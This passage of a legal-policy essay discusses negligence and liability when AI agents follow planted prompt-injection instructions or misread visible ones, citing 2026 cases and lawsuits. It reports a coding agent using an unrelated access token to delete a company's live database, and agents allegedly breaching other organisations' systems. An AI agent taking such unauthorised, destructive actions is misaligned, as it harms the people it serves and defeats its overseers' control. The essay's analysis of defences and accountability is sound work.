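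Those examples are good reasons not to punish a deployer for choosing one promising defence over another, but they don't rule out a standard of care. Drivers must take reasonable care although nobody can eliminate road accidents. A court can also judge an agent's permissions without settling which model is most resistant. Bush and Gray note that it is particularly dangerous to combine sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and that removing any one of the three can prevent a catastrophic leak. A judge could reasonably ask why an agent had all three if it only needed to look up opening hours.

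The unsolved problem matters more for compensation. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. In the example above, Firm A has taken every precaution worth its cost, but its clients still lose an average of $800 a year and can't recover it from the firm. Across 1,000 similar firms, clients would lose $800,000 a year. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would make the firms bear that cost. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it isn't a defence for Firm B.

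Juries may also judge deployers too harshly in hindsight. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable sign of weak safeguards. Records of what the deployer tested and why it accepted the remaining risk would help it respond. Its own promises could count against it, as Guess's did. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, claimants may use a company's internal AI policies and public statements as evidence of the care it should have taken.

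### Dividing the fault

Several parties can be legally responsible for one loss. Suppose a jury values a theft from Firm B's client at $40,000 and assigns 75% of the fault to the thief, 20% to the firm and 5% to the model's developer. If each owes only its own share and nobody can find the thief, the client recovers $10,000 from the firm and the developer.

American states differ on this. Under section 14 of the American Law Institute's later *Restatement* on apportioning liability (2000), someone who fails to protect a person from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing is also liable for the wrongdoer's share. The client could then collect $38,000 from Firm B, which could try to recover the thief's part if the thief were found. This rule suits planted instructions because their authors are often anonymous, and without it a careless deployer would benefit when the thief stayed hidden.

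The developer's share should depend on what it knew and what it told its customers. A developer that published its model's weaknesses and recommended safeguards has a good argument that Firm B should have used those safeguards. A developer that advertised its model as immune to planted instructions would be in much the same position as Guess. David C warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

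The firm's poor safeguards don't excuse the thief, and the thief can't always use them to reduce the damages. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Pakistan National Shipping Corporation* (2002), the House of Lords held that a person sued for deceit can't reduce the damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness.

If Firm A's client had been the victim instead, the firm would not have been at fault because it had taken reasonable care. The thief's share would have risen to most or all of the loss.

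### Authors who meant no harm

Software sometimes leaves hidden text in the documents it produces, which Melo & Alcântara call accidental contamination. Their examples include tiny footer text in documents from business software and image descriptions that an AI tool wrote automatically. Bush and Gray also mention the invisible text layers that make scanned pages searchable or help people who use screen readers.

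Melo & Alcântara would distinguish such an accident from a deliberate injection by examining whether the hidden feature has a legitimate use in that type of document, what the text says, and whether the same pattern appears in other documents from the same source. They think software does not accidentally produce commands addressed to an AI system. That is usually right, but it shows only that somebody wrote the command, not that they meant it for this reader. A lawyer might tell an AI drafting assistant to ignore the attached exhibits, and a template could carry that instruction into a later petition without anyone noticing.

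Whether such an accident is negligent depends on who could have prevented it. An individual lawyer may have no reason to suspect that a file contains an old instruction. A company whose software leaves deleted drafts in millions of documents could fix the problem once, and would have little excuse for not doing so after users reported it. DFRLab found five cases in which the FTC criticised companies for lacking a proper process to handle reports of security weaknesses.

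Agents can also misread ordinary visible instructions. Suppose the museum posts a note on its page to ask volunteers to delete last year's files, and a visitor's agent deletes the visitor's files instead. The museum wrote the note for people who knew which files it meant, and a reasonable museum would probably not have foreseen the accident. The author of an agent skill should be more careful, because they write instructions expecting agents to follow them. If the skill tells agents to empty a folder before starting work, its author should consider what other people may keep in a folder with that name.

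An AI agent can accidentally do serious damage without any planted text. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database. According to the law firm Wilk Auslander, PocketOS recovered the data because its cloud provider had backups that the agent hadn't reached.

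If a leftover note had prompted that deletion, the note's author would have deserved little of the blame. The agent could do so much damage because it had access to a token that could delete the database. The companies that controlled the token and its permissions could have prevented the accident much more easily than a stranger who had never heard of PocketOS.

### Rulings and lawsuits in 2026

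As of early December 2026, there appears to be no negligence ruling about an agent that followed a planted instruction. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question "wide open".

The closest court decisions concern what AI systems tell people. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In July, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation claim over statements by a Google chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Neither court decided how carefully a company must protect an agent from strangers, but the German court's reasoning would make it harder for a deployer to blame users for trusting its product.

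Lawsuits over agents' actions have also begun. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law over tests in which about 700 of the company's agents allegedly reached other organisations' systems (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). A public interest law group had sued OpenAI in September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI was running these agents itself, so a ruling might do little to clarify the liability of a deployer whose agent obeyed someone else.

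The FTC may act before the courts settle the matter. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety evaluator METR. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, argues that existing law already covers companies' agents, and that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That comparison works well when the company gave the instruction, but with the museum page, the thief gave it and the company supplied the tool. The FTC would still have to show that the company had been careless in letting a stranger use the tool, or had misled its customers about the danger.
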